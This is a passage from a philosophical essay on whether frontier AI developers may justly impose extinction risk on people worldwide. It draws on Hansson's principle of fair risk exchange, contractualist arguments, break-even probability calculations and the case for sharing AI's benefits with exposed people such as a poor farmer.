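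People who favour adding up risks can reply that always choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths leads to the fewest actual deaths over time. Hansson accepts this for seat-belt laws, where there are hundreds of deaths a year and chance variation averages out. The argument fails for nuclear war, because no run of good decisions elsewhere could make up for a nuclear war. Extinction is an even clearer case, since nobody would be left to make the later decisions.

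A right against all risk goes too far the other way. If you live in Stockholm, a stranger's drive across town makes your death very slightly more likely. A strict right would let you forbid the trip, and the stranger could forbid your trips too. Limiting the right to risks above some small probability is hard to justify, as the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out. People who believe in rights of this kind think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they have no natural place to set that threshold.

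Hansson therefore looks at what the exposed person gets in return. A rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it would still end all traffic, because a stranger's car trip does nothing for you. But you benefit a lot from the practice of letting people drive. Others may endanger you slightly by driving, you may do the same to them, and everyone can be better off.

That covers only people who exchange the same risk, which Hansson calls apples for apples. He also wants to permit other exchanges. Suppose you breathe fumes from a factory whose product you never use, while the people who use it breathe fumes from a distant factory that makes things you buy. He therefore allows any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

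A system of risk-taking can work to everybody's advantage and still seem unfair. In a society of two classes, for example, the upper class could live in safety while the lower class did all the dangerous work and ended up only marginally better off than people living outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore requires the system to be equitable, so that exposed people get a fair share of its advantages. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added that one can require such a system to remove, or compensate for, the social inequalities that disease and disability cause.

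Under Hansson's rule, an AI company has to give reasons why a particular person, such as the farmer in Malawi, should face the risk. Ordinary risk analysis requires it to show that the total benefits of its work exceed the total risks. Hansson also thinks that risking your own life to earn a fortune differs morally from risking somebody else's, both of which AI founders do.

Even a good enough system overrides the right not to be exposed to risk but does not cancel it. Hansson and Martin Peterson have written about the obligations that remain when someone justifiably exposes others to a risk. A company that passed the test would presumably still have to keep reducing the danger and tell people about it.

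### The later version

Hansson's 2013 book, *The Ethics of Risk*, has a chapter on fair exchanges of risk, with a section on justice and equal influence. The version of the principle that people usually quote from it has more conditions than the earlier one:

1. The exposure belongs to a social practice of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
2. The practice persistently seeks justice, even if it hasn't reached it.
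3. The person in fact accepts the practice by making use of its advantages.
4. The person has as much influence over the exposure as everyone similarly exposed could have without losing the benefits that justify it.

Requiring a practice to seek justice is more realistic than requiring it to be equitable already. No country distributes its risks quite fairly, so the stricter requirement would rule out nearly everything. The condition on influence does not give each person a veto. Residents of a town can share influence over traffic by voting on speed limits, but if each of them had a veto, the town would have no cars.

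The 2004 rule also differs from the later statements in that it forbids any exposure that fails the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson writes that an exposure can count as acceptable if it passes. This leaves open whether something else could justify an exposure that fails, so a company responsible for one could still look for another defence.

### Which system AI belongs to

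Whether the risk is fair depends heavily on what counts as the system. A company could define the system as a single product, all frontier AI development, or modern technology as a whole. Modern technology is the most convenient choice, because vaccines, phones and fertiliser have helped even the farmer in Malawi. The company could then describe AI as part of a system of technical progress that works to the farmer's advantage, though the makers of almost any technology could make the same argument.

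Suppose the farmer can expect another 40 years of life with modern technology and 10 without it, and that a new project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and does nothing for him. He is still far better off with both the technology and the project than with neither. He would be better off even after 137 such projects, when humanity would have had only a one in four chance of surviving. If the principle permitted this, one valuable practice could justify many unrelated dangers.

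An obvious repair is to ignore benefits that people would have without the risk, but a strict version of it would rule out too much. The farmer can keep the vaccines whether or not anyone builds a more capable model, so vaccines can't justify the model. The 2013 condition on influence suggests something similar, because it mentions the benefits that justify the exposure. But the strict version would also rule out the two factories, since you could still buy the same things if the factory beside you closed. The factories are acceptable because the policy that allows them treats all neighbourhoods alike, and everybody does better if factories may emit a little than if none may.

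Hansson doesn't say this explicitly, but his traffic example works the same way, so it seems best to compare general policies. A policy that let any company run a 1% risk of extinction to make a useful product would soon be to nobody's advantage, because thousands of companies have useful products. A defender of frontier AI needs a narrower policy, perhaps one that allows such a risk only for exceptional benefits. The system to be judged is then frontier AI itself, with its own benefits and dangers, and the benefits of technical progress in general no longer help justify the risk.

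### Advantage over what

Whether frontier AI works to someone's advantage also depends on the alternative. The gains that count differ a great deal:

| The alternative | Gains that count in favour of frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Living outside society | Every benefit of society, so almost anything passes |
| A world that never had AI | Everything AI has done and will do |
| Today's models, but no more capable ones | Only what more capable models would add |
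| The same models, built later and with more testing | Only the value of having them sooner |

Hansson's two-class society shows that comparing a system with life outside society is too easy a test. If the decision is whether to keep building more capable models, the relevant comparison is with the models people already have. If it is how fast to build them, the comparison is with building the same models more slowly. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure could gain a lot from speed, but a healthy child gains little from having the cure two years earlier.

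Each comparison also requires an estimate of the danger. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. You would say you knew it wasn't loaded, but if someone then pointed it at your head and asked if they could pull the trigger, you could sensibly refuse. He thinks how sure we need to be depends on what we stand to lose. For non-experts, he adds, the largest part of the risk may be the chance that the experts are wrong. So a company's finding that its model is safe might be good enough for its own planning but too weak to show others that the risk works to their advantage.

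Drivers benefit from the roads while they bear the risk of using them, but much of what AI could do for poor people, such as providing new medicines, lies in the future. A later benefit can still count toward making a risk fair. Young workers pay into pension systems for decades before they receive anything, but the law gives them a claim, and they can see older people drawing their pensions. A poor farmer has no such claim on the gains from AI, and a catastrophe could come before he receives any of them. HIV drugs took many years to reach most of the Africans who needed them, which is a reason not to count a promised benefit as an actual one.

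The requirement that the practice seek justice is a little easier to satisfy. ChatGPT use has grown fastest in the poorest countries, which is some evidence that access is becoming more equal. But a company might offer a free version only while that suits its business. A commitment that the company kept through a bad year would be better evidence that it is seeking justice.

### Acceptance and influence

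If people accept a practice by using it, about five in six people worldwide had not accepted generative AI by late 2025. It is also unclear what users have accepted. A student who asks a free chatbot for help with homework accepts that product, and perhaps the danger it poses now, but it is a stretch to say the student accepts a race to build far more capable systems.

Refusing to use AI also doesn't remove exposure to its risks. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume rejected a similar idea, that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. The condition has the same weakness for road traffic, because a pedestrian can't easily live without roads. Use is therefore at best a sign that people find a practice worthwhile.

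That makes influence more important. Extinction would kill everyone, so all eight billion of us are "similarly exposed." The heads of a few companies and the governments of a few countries have nearly all the influence, and the farmer has almost none. The condition allows this only if a more equal arrangement would destroy the benefits that justify the risk.

A worldwide vote on every new model might well destroy the benefits of AI, but less drastic arrangements probably wouldn't. Airline passengers have regulators who can ground an unsafe plane, and people still fly. Any oversight may slow a company down, but a delay of a few months postpones most of the benefits without destroying them. Frontier AI probably fails this condition more clearly than any other.

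Even if everyone had equal influence, the majority might vote to take the gamble. People in the minority could still complain if the gamble didn't work to their advantage, because Hansson requires that as well as equal influence.

### Danger without a single culprit

Deciding who should have influence over what is harder when no single decision creates the danger. *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017), by the philosopher Aaron James, addresses this problem, and Keating reviewed it for the legal scholarship website Jotwell. Systemic risks come from large numbers of people acting together, sometimes without realising it. Everyone's driving, flying and heating together change the climate, for example, though one person's drive to work doesn't. James is mainly concerned with financial risks that threaten the livelihoods of millions.

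James thinks that doing more good than harm, a common defense of such systems, isn't enough to justify them. If poorer people bear more of the risk and richer people get most of the benefit, the poorer people can fairly complain that their fellow citizens are treating them unjustly.

James argues that imposing a systemic risk on vulnerable people can be objectionable even if no harm has happened yet, because it treats them as worth less. This is a reply to Hurd's view that you are not wronged by a safe that hangs over you but never falls. Keating supports James by comparing two kinds of danger. If a driver runs a red light and just misses your foot, you will be furious, but you soon get over it. If you live beside a plant that regularly releases a toxin, you can't know you have escaped harm until you are dying of something else. Living there because you can't afford to move makes it worse.

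A further defence is that nobody in the system has done anything wrong. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a response to James, describes systemic risks as the product of connected actions that are not wrong in themselves and are each a negligible cause. Because people have good reasons to take part, they share a responsibility to ensure that the risk is well regulated and fairly distributed. According to the article, James's standard is that people should take the precautions reasonably available to them, so that each person exposed has a favourable balance of expected benefits and risks.

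Parts of this apply to frontier AI. People live with the danger year after year, as they do beside the plant. A risk of extinction doesn't single out the poor, but the benefits of AI are unevenly distributed, and an engineered pandemic would probably kill far more people in developing countries. The main difference is that few companies build frontier AI, so each company's work affects the risk, whereas one driver leaving the car at home would make no difference to the climate.

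### Several companies racing

If five companies build similar models and each runs an independent 0.2% risk of extinction, the total risk is about 1%. Each company might compare its own 0.2% with all of its model's benefits and conclude that the risk is worth taking. But if four good models are already available, a fifth adds little benefit for most users and as much risk as the first. Each company could therefore pass Hansson's test on its own even if the five together fail it, so the test should apply to the race as a whole.

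Competition among AI companies keeps prices down, which is the main reason to expect the gains to spread widely. A single company working slowly might be safer, but it could charge what it liked. People exposed to the risks would do best if the companies competed on price and quality under the same safety rules, as airlines do. If so, a race without such rules fails the test, because people could have nearly all its benefits with less danger.

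No company can make the distribution of AI's risks fair on its own. If one spends an extra six months on testing, its customers may go to a rival that doesn't, and the rival's model is as dangerous as before. James wants new forms of governance for cases like this. Keating suggests reviving and extending enterprise liability, which would help with harms that companies can pay for. For larger harms, the rules would have to apply before the harm occurs.

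The race also excuses each company less than it may think. If one of the five stops, the total risk falls from about 1% to about 0.8%, a reduction that matters when eight billion people are exposed. A company that continues because it believes the others will still shares the responsibility for establishing common rules. It cannot justify its haste by blaming its rivals if it also lobbies against rules that would bind them all.

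### Whether the principle forbids anything

Hansson calls his rule a preliminary proposal that needs specifying in several respects. Though vague, it still forbids clear cases, such as a polluting plant that enriches a whole country while the people living nearby get ill and receive little of the money. Courts have applied "reasonable care", a similarly vague standard, for well over a century, and their decisions gradually gave it meaning. Frontier AI has few such precedents. The role combinations that Hansson flags in his later method help to show which arrangements need scrutiny, but they don't determine what is equitable.

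"Equitable" could mean that everyone gets an equal share of the gains, that shares match the risk people bear, or that everyone gets at least a decent minimum. For most technologies, these standards differ a lot. With extinction, the first two require nearly the same division because everyone bears the same risk. By either of them, the present division of the gains from AI is far from equitable. A decent minimum is easier for companies to meet, since free chatbots and cheaper medicines might provide it. So the vagueness of "equitable" matters most to someone who thinks a minimum is enough.

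The opposite objection is that the principle is too strict. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts a collectivist principle, which lets a benefit to anyone justify a risk, with an individualist one, which counts only benefits to the exposed person. The individualist principle would let small minorities block progress that helps everyone else. Hansson's appeal to a whole system avoids much of this problem, because someone who loses from one factory can gain from the next. It helps less when someone gains nothing from frontier AI but faces the same risk as its owners. If nearly everyone benefited, it would seem unreasonable to let a few people who gained nothing stop the work. But most people in the world don't yet use AI, and many of them have benefited little from it indirectly.

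## Whether each exposed person must expect to gain

Contractualist moral philosophers share Hansson's focus on the individual. They hold that an act is right only if you could justify it to each affected person individually. In T. M. Scanlon's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject".

Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) shows how contractualism differs from adding up benefits. Suppose you can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare a large number of people a mild headache. If you add up benefits, enough headaches will outweigh Ann's life. A contractualist compares Ann's claim with each headache sufferer's claim separately and saves Ann. Rüger quotes Rahul Kumar's *Risking and Wronging* (2015), which recommends the principle that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least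 acceptable.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

Risk complicates the comparison, because a person could complain about the chance of a harm or about the harm itself. Rüger discusses a case from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors use one of these vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
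|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child lives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Chancy | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying, and the rest recover fully | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Selective | 1,000 children whom the doctors can name die, and the rest recover fully | Death | Death |

Some contractualists judge ex post. Zameska explains that they count the whole harm however unlikely it was. They would choose the paralysing vaccine, since some child is practically certain to die with either of the others. Frick judges ex ante and chooses the chancy one. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the expected score for each child is 9.99 with the chancy vaccine and 8 with the paralysing one. A doctor with only one patient would choose the chancy vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to each of the million children.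 Frick concludes that if one option gives every person better prospects than any other, we should choose it.

If we judge risks ex post, by their actual outcomes, no benefit could easily justify any chance of extinction, because everyone would have a complaint about dying. The same standard would also make air travel hard to justify. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James described the dilemma for contractualists. Those who look at actual outcomes struggle to justify the risks of most public policy, while those who look only at expected outcomes may end up with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes a middle way that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

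Rüger thinks Frick's approach depends too much on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring the people in them and leaving each at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are better if the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.6 on average against 9.5), so Frick's approach lets someone die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a moral difference.

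The objection matters for AI because a company might say that nobody knows who will miss out on the benefits, so everyone's prospects are good. Frick allows people to act in ignorance when finding out more would be too burdensome. But it is easy to find out that people without internet access get less from AI than people with it, so a company can't use ignorance as an excuse in their case.

Kumar also has an answer to Hurd's view that a risk wrongs nobody unless it causes harm. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, he holds that you wrong people when you fail to treat them as people who are owed a justification. On that view, a company that considered only the total benefits of its models would wrong the farmer in Malawi even if no catastrophe happened.

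### The break-even probability

If each exposed person must expect to gain, the risk has to stay below everyone's break-even probability. Let L be the number of years a person can expect to live if nobody builds more capable AI. Let g be the gain if AI goes well, measured in years of life. A person who would give up two years of life for the extra health and income has a g of 2. If p is the chance that AI kills everyone, the person expects (1 − p)(L + g) years' worth of life with AI and L without it. The two are equal when p reaches the break-even probability:

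p* = g / (L + g)

A person with a small g can accept a risk of roughly g/L.

Consider three people with invented but not implausible figures, who all face a 1% chance of extinction:

| Person | L | g | Break-even probability | Expected change at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer in her forties | 40 | 2 | 4.8% | +1.58 years |
| Elderly heart patient | 10 | 5 | 33% | +4.85 years |
| Young farmer | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% | −0.40 years |

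Together they expect to gain about six years, so the project passes any test based on totals or averages. It fails a test that requires each person to expect a gain, because the farmer expects to lose about 146 days. At a 10% risk, the lower end of Amodei's 2023 estimate, the programmer would also expect to lose, and only the heart patient would still expect to gain.

The farmer has the most years to lose and the least to gain, as may many young people in poor countries. Because everyone faces the same risk, the developer can't offer each person the level that suits them, as a doctor can with surgery. The developer could impose a risk of at most 0.2%, the farmer's limit, on all three.

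### What economists and philosophers have calculated

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, analyzes how long society should run a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% each year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). Jones starts this multiple at six, and it rises as people get richer.

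The ratio rises faster if extra money loses its value more quickly as people get richer. If well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption c, measured relative to today's level, the ratio is 6 + ln c. It reaches ten after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If extra money loses value faster, so that well-being falls short of a ceiling by an amount proportional to 1/c, the ratio is 7c − 1. It then reaches ten after about four and a half years, at a total risk of roughly 4%.

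Everyone in this example gets the same growth. Suppose instead that AI raised one person's consumption by only 2% a year, starting from the same income. That person would need six units of growth for each unit of risk but would get only two, so they would not want to run the technology at all.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They study AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people and might then take over. They find that a planner acting for a representative individual would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and would often prefer not to build such AI if that chance can't be reduced to zero. The planner would favor building it despite the risk only if well-being can grow without limit as people get richer, and even then would pay a lot for safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and including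 these would strengthen their case for caution.

A representative individual receives an average share of the gains. In the good scenario, a benevolent AI serves humanity as a whole. Someone who expects a smaller share has more reason to refuse the gamble, while a dying patient might accept it even if the average person would not.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a gain of 1,360 years, building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, that threshold would be 33%.

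Bostrom also calculates whether it pays to wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after success and r the yearly rate at which the danger declines. Waiting lengthens expected life only if the initial risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year, the average person, with 40 years left, should want to delay the launch only if the initial risk is above about 19%. The threshold is 48% for a person with ten years left and 11% for a child with 70 years left. At an initial risk of 15%, the average person should therefore want an immediate launch, but the child should want a delay.

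Bostrom discusses this conflict and thinks that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier. He says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy, and he leaves aside whether some countries or developers would gain more than others. That omission is serious for the test of individual gain, because poor people have most to gain from an early launch only if the treatments reach them. A farmer who never receives them has a g nearer to 0.1 than to 1,360.

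The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that extinction only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. He believes everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. But by the same reasoning a murder only rearranges a death, and most people object to murder because of the years the victim loses, which L measures. Decker is right that people accept small risks every day for lesser pleasures, but they mostly choose those risks themselves. His claim about what everyone would accept is a guess about a deal that nobody can yet promise to each person.

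Scott Aaronson presents 2% as his own personal limit. Someone with 40 years left who accepts a 2% risk must expect AI to add the equivalent of at least ten months of life. That is a modest hope for a computer scientist, but his limit is still ten times the farmer's.

### Attitudes to risk

The break-even formula also assumes that people care only about their average number of years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He allows for this by making each extra year count for a little less than the one before. With the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the limits in the example fall to about 3.5% for the programmer, 26% for the heart patient and 0.15% for the farmer. Thoma (2024) argues in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* that health economists have no good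 reason to ignore people's attitudes to risk, since caution about a life-changing gamble can be rational.

Tobey Scharding's *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that some people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that existing contractualist theories would set, because people differ in how much risk they will take. It proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it.

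Setting the limit at the average risk people would accept takes their preferences seriously, but it again relies on an average. Suppose three people have the same L and g but differ in caution, and would accept risks of 4.8%, 3.5% and 0.5%. The average is 2.9%, so a risk of 2.5% would be allowed, although it is five times what the most cautious person would accept. People who share a risk have to compromise, but it is not clear why the cautious person couldn't reasonably reject this compromise, especially if lowering the risk would only delay the benefits for everyone else.

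### Does everyone get a veto?

Taken literally, a requirement that everyone expect to gain would stop almost everything, because someone who will die tomorrow would not expect to gain at any level of risk.

Scanlon avoids part of this problem by considering only reasons that come from people's general situation, not from their unusual tastes. A hermit who dislikes electricity therefore can't block a power grid. But the farmer's complaint remains, because a great many people are in a similar situation.

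Most contractualists don't require every person to gain. They compare the strongest complaint against going ahead with the strongest complaint against stopping. Suppose a vaccine kills one recipient in a million. A recipient with 50 years left to live who gets no protection from it loses 26 minutes of life on average, while a child who would otherwise die of the disease would lose decades without it. The child's complaint is far stronger, so the vaccine can go ahead even though some recipients expect to lose. Power lines that occasionally start fires can be justified in the same way, because people who depend on hospitals would lose much more without a grid than a neighbour loses by living near a line. A 1% chance of extinction from AI would reduce that neighbour's life expectancy by 10,000 times as much as a one-in-a-million risk of death.

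But the same comparison can be far too permissive about AI. For the programmer, the heart patient and the farmer, the limits are:

| Rule | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| Everyone must expect to gain | 0.2% |
| The three together must expect to gain | 6.6% |
| The strongest complaint against going ahead must be weaker than the strongest against stopping | 7.8% |

At a 7% risk, the heart patient would expect to gain almost four years and the farmer to lose 3.4, so the patient would have the stronger complaint even though the group as a whole would lose. If there were also a child with one year to live who would gain 60 years from a cure, the limit set by comparing complaints would rise to 54%, and hardly anyone would accept that risk to all of humanity to save one child.

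A contractualist can reply that endangering someone is harder to justify than failing to help them. A surgeon may not take a healthy stranger's organs to save a dying patient, however much the patient would gain. Similarly, a company that exposes the farmer to a risk of extinction needs a stronger justification than one that leaves the heart patient without a cure it never promised. That seems right, but contractualists haven't agreed how much more the farmer's complaint should count than the patient's. If it always outweighs the patient's, the person who benefits least again has a veto.

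The farmer's complaint is easier to judge when the project could go ahead in other ways. The company could reduce the risk to 0.2% with more testing, or give her something worth about five months of life, so that she would expect to gain even at a 1% risk. If the other two would lose much less from either change than she now stands to lose, she can reasonably reject the project as it is without denying anyone the cure. Her case would be weaker if the only choice were between this project and none.

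### Children and the survival of humanity

Under Bostrom's model, a 58-year-old with about 25 years left should accept a risk of up to 98%. In his reply, *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls Bostrom's acceleration of AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He may not expect to live for the 1,400 years the model assumes, but people can also have more to lose than their own lives.

If the heart patient has a grandchild who has 70 years left and would gain two more from AI, and he values each of those years half as much as his own, his L rises from 10 to 45 and his g from 5 to 6. His break-even probability falls from 33% to 12%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) contains a related warning that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

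Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. If the young farmer's mother had five years left and a cure would give her another five, counting her years half as much as the farmer's own would raise the farmer's limit from 0.2% to 4.7%. But the limit rises only if the cure reaches her. Where AI brings few benefits, the old would also gain little, so concern for relatives would do little to raise anyone's limit.

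Contractualists compare people's stakes one by one rather than adding them up, so counting a grandchild's life in both the grandchild's stake and the grandparent's is not double counting. But it gives people with large families a stronger complaint, which seems unfair to those who have nobody. Checking the grandchild's own break-even probability as well avoids relying on anyone else's affection.

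The survival of humanity is harder for contractualists to take into account because, as Rüger explains, they allow only personal reasons for rejecting a principle. This excludes the value that a long human future would have in itself. But the future also matters to people personally. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew that humanity would die out soon after us. A teacher or a cancer researcher would therefore have a complaint about extinction beyond the loss of their own remaining years.

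Suppose the programmer would give up ten years of her life to ensure that humanity continues. Her limit then falls from 4.8% to 2/52, or 3.8%. If AI also lowered the chance of extinction from other causes by one percentage point, as Aaronson hopes it might, that would be worth half a year to her and bring the limit back to 4.8%. Concern for humanity can therefore count for or against developing AI, depending on how dangerous the world would be without more capable AI. The farmer's own gain is so small that this concern makes little difference for her unless AI would make the world safer.

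## Benefit-sharing as a condition for exposing people to risk

If a farmer can reasonably reject a project that risks her life and gives her almost nothing, the developer could answer her objection by giving her more. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) made an early case for such benefit-sharing in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would bear the risk too if someone built superintelligence, so they think fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

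### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody may expose a person to a grave risk without a justification that they could offer to that person.
2. Gains to other people are not such a justification.
3. A large enough share of the gains for the exposed person is one.
4. Frontier AI exposes everyone to a grave risk.
5. So its developers must see to it that each exposed person gets a large enough share.

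"Large enough" means that the person expects to be better off than if the work stopped.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because something other than a share of the gains might justify the risk. If the girl grew up, understood the danger and agreed to it without getting anything in return, her agreement would justify it. But developers can't get agreement from each of eight billion people, so in practice a share is the main possible justification left.

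People who favour benefit-sharing can also mean different things by it:

- **Necessary:** a company that doesn't share may not impose the risk, and one that does share may still need something else, such as permission.
- **Sufficient:** once each person expects to gain, the company may go ahead without asking.
- **Mitigating:** imposing the risk without consent stays wrong whatever people receive, but keeping all the gains makes it worse.

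Premise 3, which would make sharing sufficient, is the most open to doubt. If the taxi driver jumped the bridge, landed safely and handed each passenger a sum they would gladly have accepted beforehand, the passengers could still be angry that he didn't ask. A surgeon also wrongs a competent adult by operating against her will, even if the operation does her good. Small children are different, because others have to decide for them and may do so in their interest.

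Bostrom and colleagues think anyone who cares about fairness should count benefit-sharing in favour of one path of AI development over another, but they leave open whether it makes the risk permissible. They also propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people when someone else's activity exposes them to risk. They think the case for this is strongest when full compensation would be impossible afterwards because the victim is dead or the perpetrator lacks the money.

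### How large the share must be

Turned around, the break-even formula gives the gain a person needs at a given risk. For someone with 50 years left who faces a 1% risk of extinction, it is 0.01 × 50 / 0.99, or about 0.505 years. That is roughly six months. For other risks, the gain she needs is:

| Risk of extinction | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 days |
| 1% | 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
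| 10% | 5.6 years |
| 25% | 16.7 years |

To offset a 1% risk of immediate death, a child with 70 years left would need to gain eight and a half months of life if they survive, and someone with ten years left would need 37 days.

The 1% is only an illustration. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 5% for each of the 24 risks they rated, even with cost-effective countermeasures. But those figures cover far more than extinction.

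An extra half-year of life may be harder to achieve through AI than it sounds. According to the World Health Organization, life expectancy at birth rose by about six years worldwide between 2000 and 2019, or about half a year every eighteen months. But AI would have to add its half-year to the gains that would have happened anyway, and much of the past rise came from saving small children, which does little for an adult farmer.

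The gain could also come as money. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as at the start of Charles Jones's example, half a year is worth about three years' consumption. Spread over 50 years, that is a raise of about 6% for life. For a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year, the raise would be about $60 a year.

The poorer half of humanity receives about 8% of the world's income, so raising all their incomes by 6% would cost about 0.5% of world output, or up to $600 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't pay that today, since it is more than four times their combined annualized revenue, but governments could. The gain could also come without any transfer if AI made farms and clinics in poor countries productive enough.

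If AI greatly expands the world economy, sharing the benefits with everyone becomes much easier to afford. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. They add that it might matter little whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something.

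For the farmer, though, going from $1,000 to $40,000 a year would be worth about 30 extra years of life, if each doubling of income adds the same amount to her well-being and a year of life is again worth six years' consumption. Her break-even probability would be 38%. Anyone who thinks sharing is sufficient would have to let a company take a 38% chance of killing everyone, without asking them, as long as it reliably paid out. Hardly anybody would accept that, which is a good reason to think sharing is at most a necessary condition.

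### When the gains go to other people

Many developers would reject premise 2 and say that the total good justifies the risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its core motivation is the belief that AGI has "tremendous benefits that outweigh these risks", provided developers take appropriate precautions. It also notes that never building AGI would be an easy way to be safe but would mean giving up those benefits.

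In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered a similar defence of pollution. He wrote that if society lets an airport go on making noise because the benefits outweigh the costs, those who benefit should actually compensate the people under the flight path. He thought it fairest for passengers to bear this cost, if that was feasible. When a project's benefits exceed its costs, the people who gain can usually compensate those who lose and still be better off. A company that expects a vast surplus therefore has a weak case for saying it cannot afford compensation.

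That reply works when the benefit is money, but less well when it is longer life. If AI finds a cure for heart disease, the patients can't give the farmer some of their extra years. Premise 2 is also too strong, since a vaccine that kills one recipient in a million can be justified even to recipients it doesn't protect. The premise is much more plausible when the others gain a cheaper assistant or a higher share price.

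Another reason to share is that it does more good overall, since $60 does more for the farmer than for a founder. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and that the developers of a transformative technology are often in that position. They admit that AI is expensive to build, but judge the cost small compared with the possible gains. However, someone who cares only about the total good would stop sharing once it slowed development so much that the losses outweighed the gains.

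Bostrom and colleagues warn that innovators who pay for the risks they impose, but receive nothing for the benefits they spread, may do less useful work than if they neither paid for the risks nor received anything for the benefits. Full liability poses the same problem for a company that keeps 2% of the value it creates. This is a good reason to fund benefit-sharing partly from taxes on everyone who gains from AI, including users.

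### Who sets the price

We don't think roofers and deep-sea fishers have sold their lives by taking money for dangerous work. They have accepted a small risk on terms they can refuse. Their case weighs against another objection, that no share of the gains could buy permission to risk someone's life because the right to life is not for sale. But the girl in Azerbaijan can't refuse the risk, and she didn't set the price.

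Nozick discusses whether people may cross someone's boundaries without permission if they compensate that person fully afterwards. He generally prefers negotiation beforehand, because nobody has a compelling theory of why one side should get all the benefits of an exchange. A gain of exactly half a year leaves the exposed person no better off than if the project had never happened, while the developers and their customers keep the remaining benefit. If she could bargain, she would ask for a share of it, so half a year is the least she could fairly receive, and the fair amount is probably higher.

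Nozick's account of productive exchange also limits what counts as a gain. An exchange is productive, roughly, if it leaves buyers better off than if the seller had nothing to do with them. A bodyguard passes this test, but a protection racket fails it because its customers pay only for relief from a danger the racketeers created. Suppose an AI system detects engineered viruses that people could make only with the help of AI. For the farmer, this reduces the harm from frontier AI, so it shouldn't count as part of her share. The case would be different if a single company's system stopped viruses made with a rival's model, since she would be worse off if that company didn't exist.

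Poor people may also accept unfair terms because they have so little. Our farmer might be glad of $60 a year in return for a 1% risk of death, while a lawyer on $100,000 would want $6,000 for the same risk. One remedy is to pay everyone what a person with an average income would need, about $900 a year. This would raise the cost of paying the poorer half of humanity from $600 billion to about $3.6 trillion a year. Whether developers owe the higher figure depends on what the payment is for. If it only has to leave the farmer better off in her own view, $60 is enough. But a developer that imposes the same risk on both people would then be valuing the farmer's life at a hundredth of the lawyer's, and she could reasonably object to that. Refusing to make a deal with her because her position is weak would leave her with nothing, so the remedy is to improve the terms.

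Some of what she would accept as payment may already be hers by right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which goes beyond having an opportunity to benefit. They give five grounds for this:

- human rights to essential goods
- the duty to do good
- the unfairness of letting people's prospects depend on where they were born
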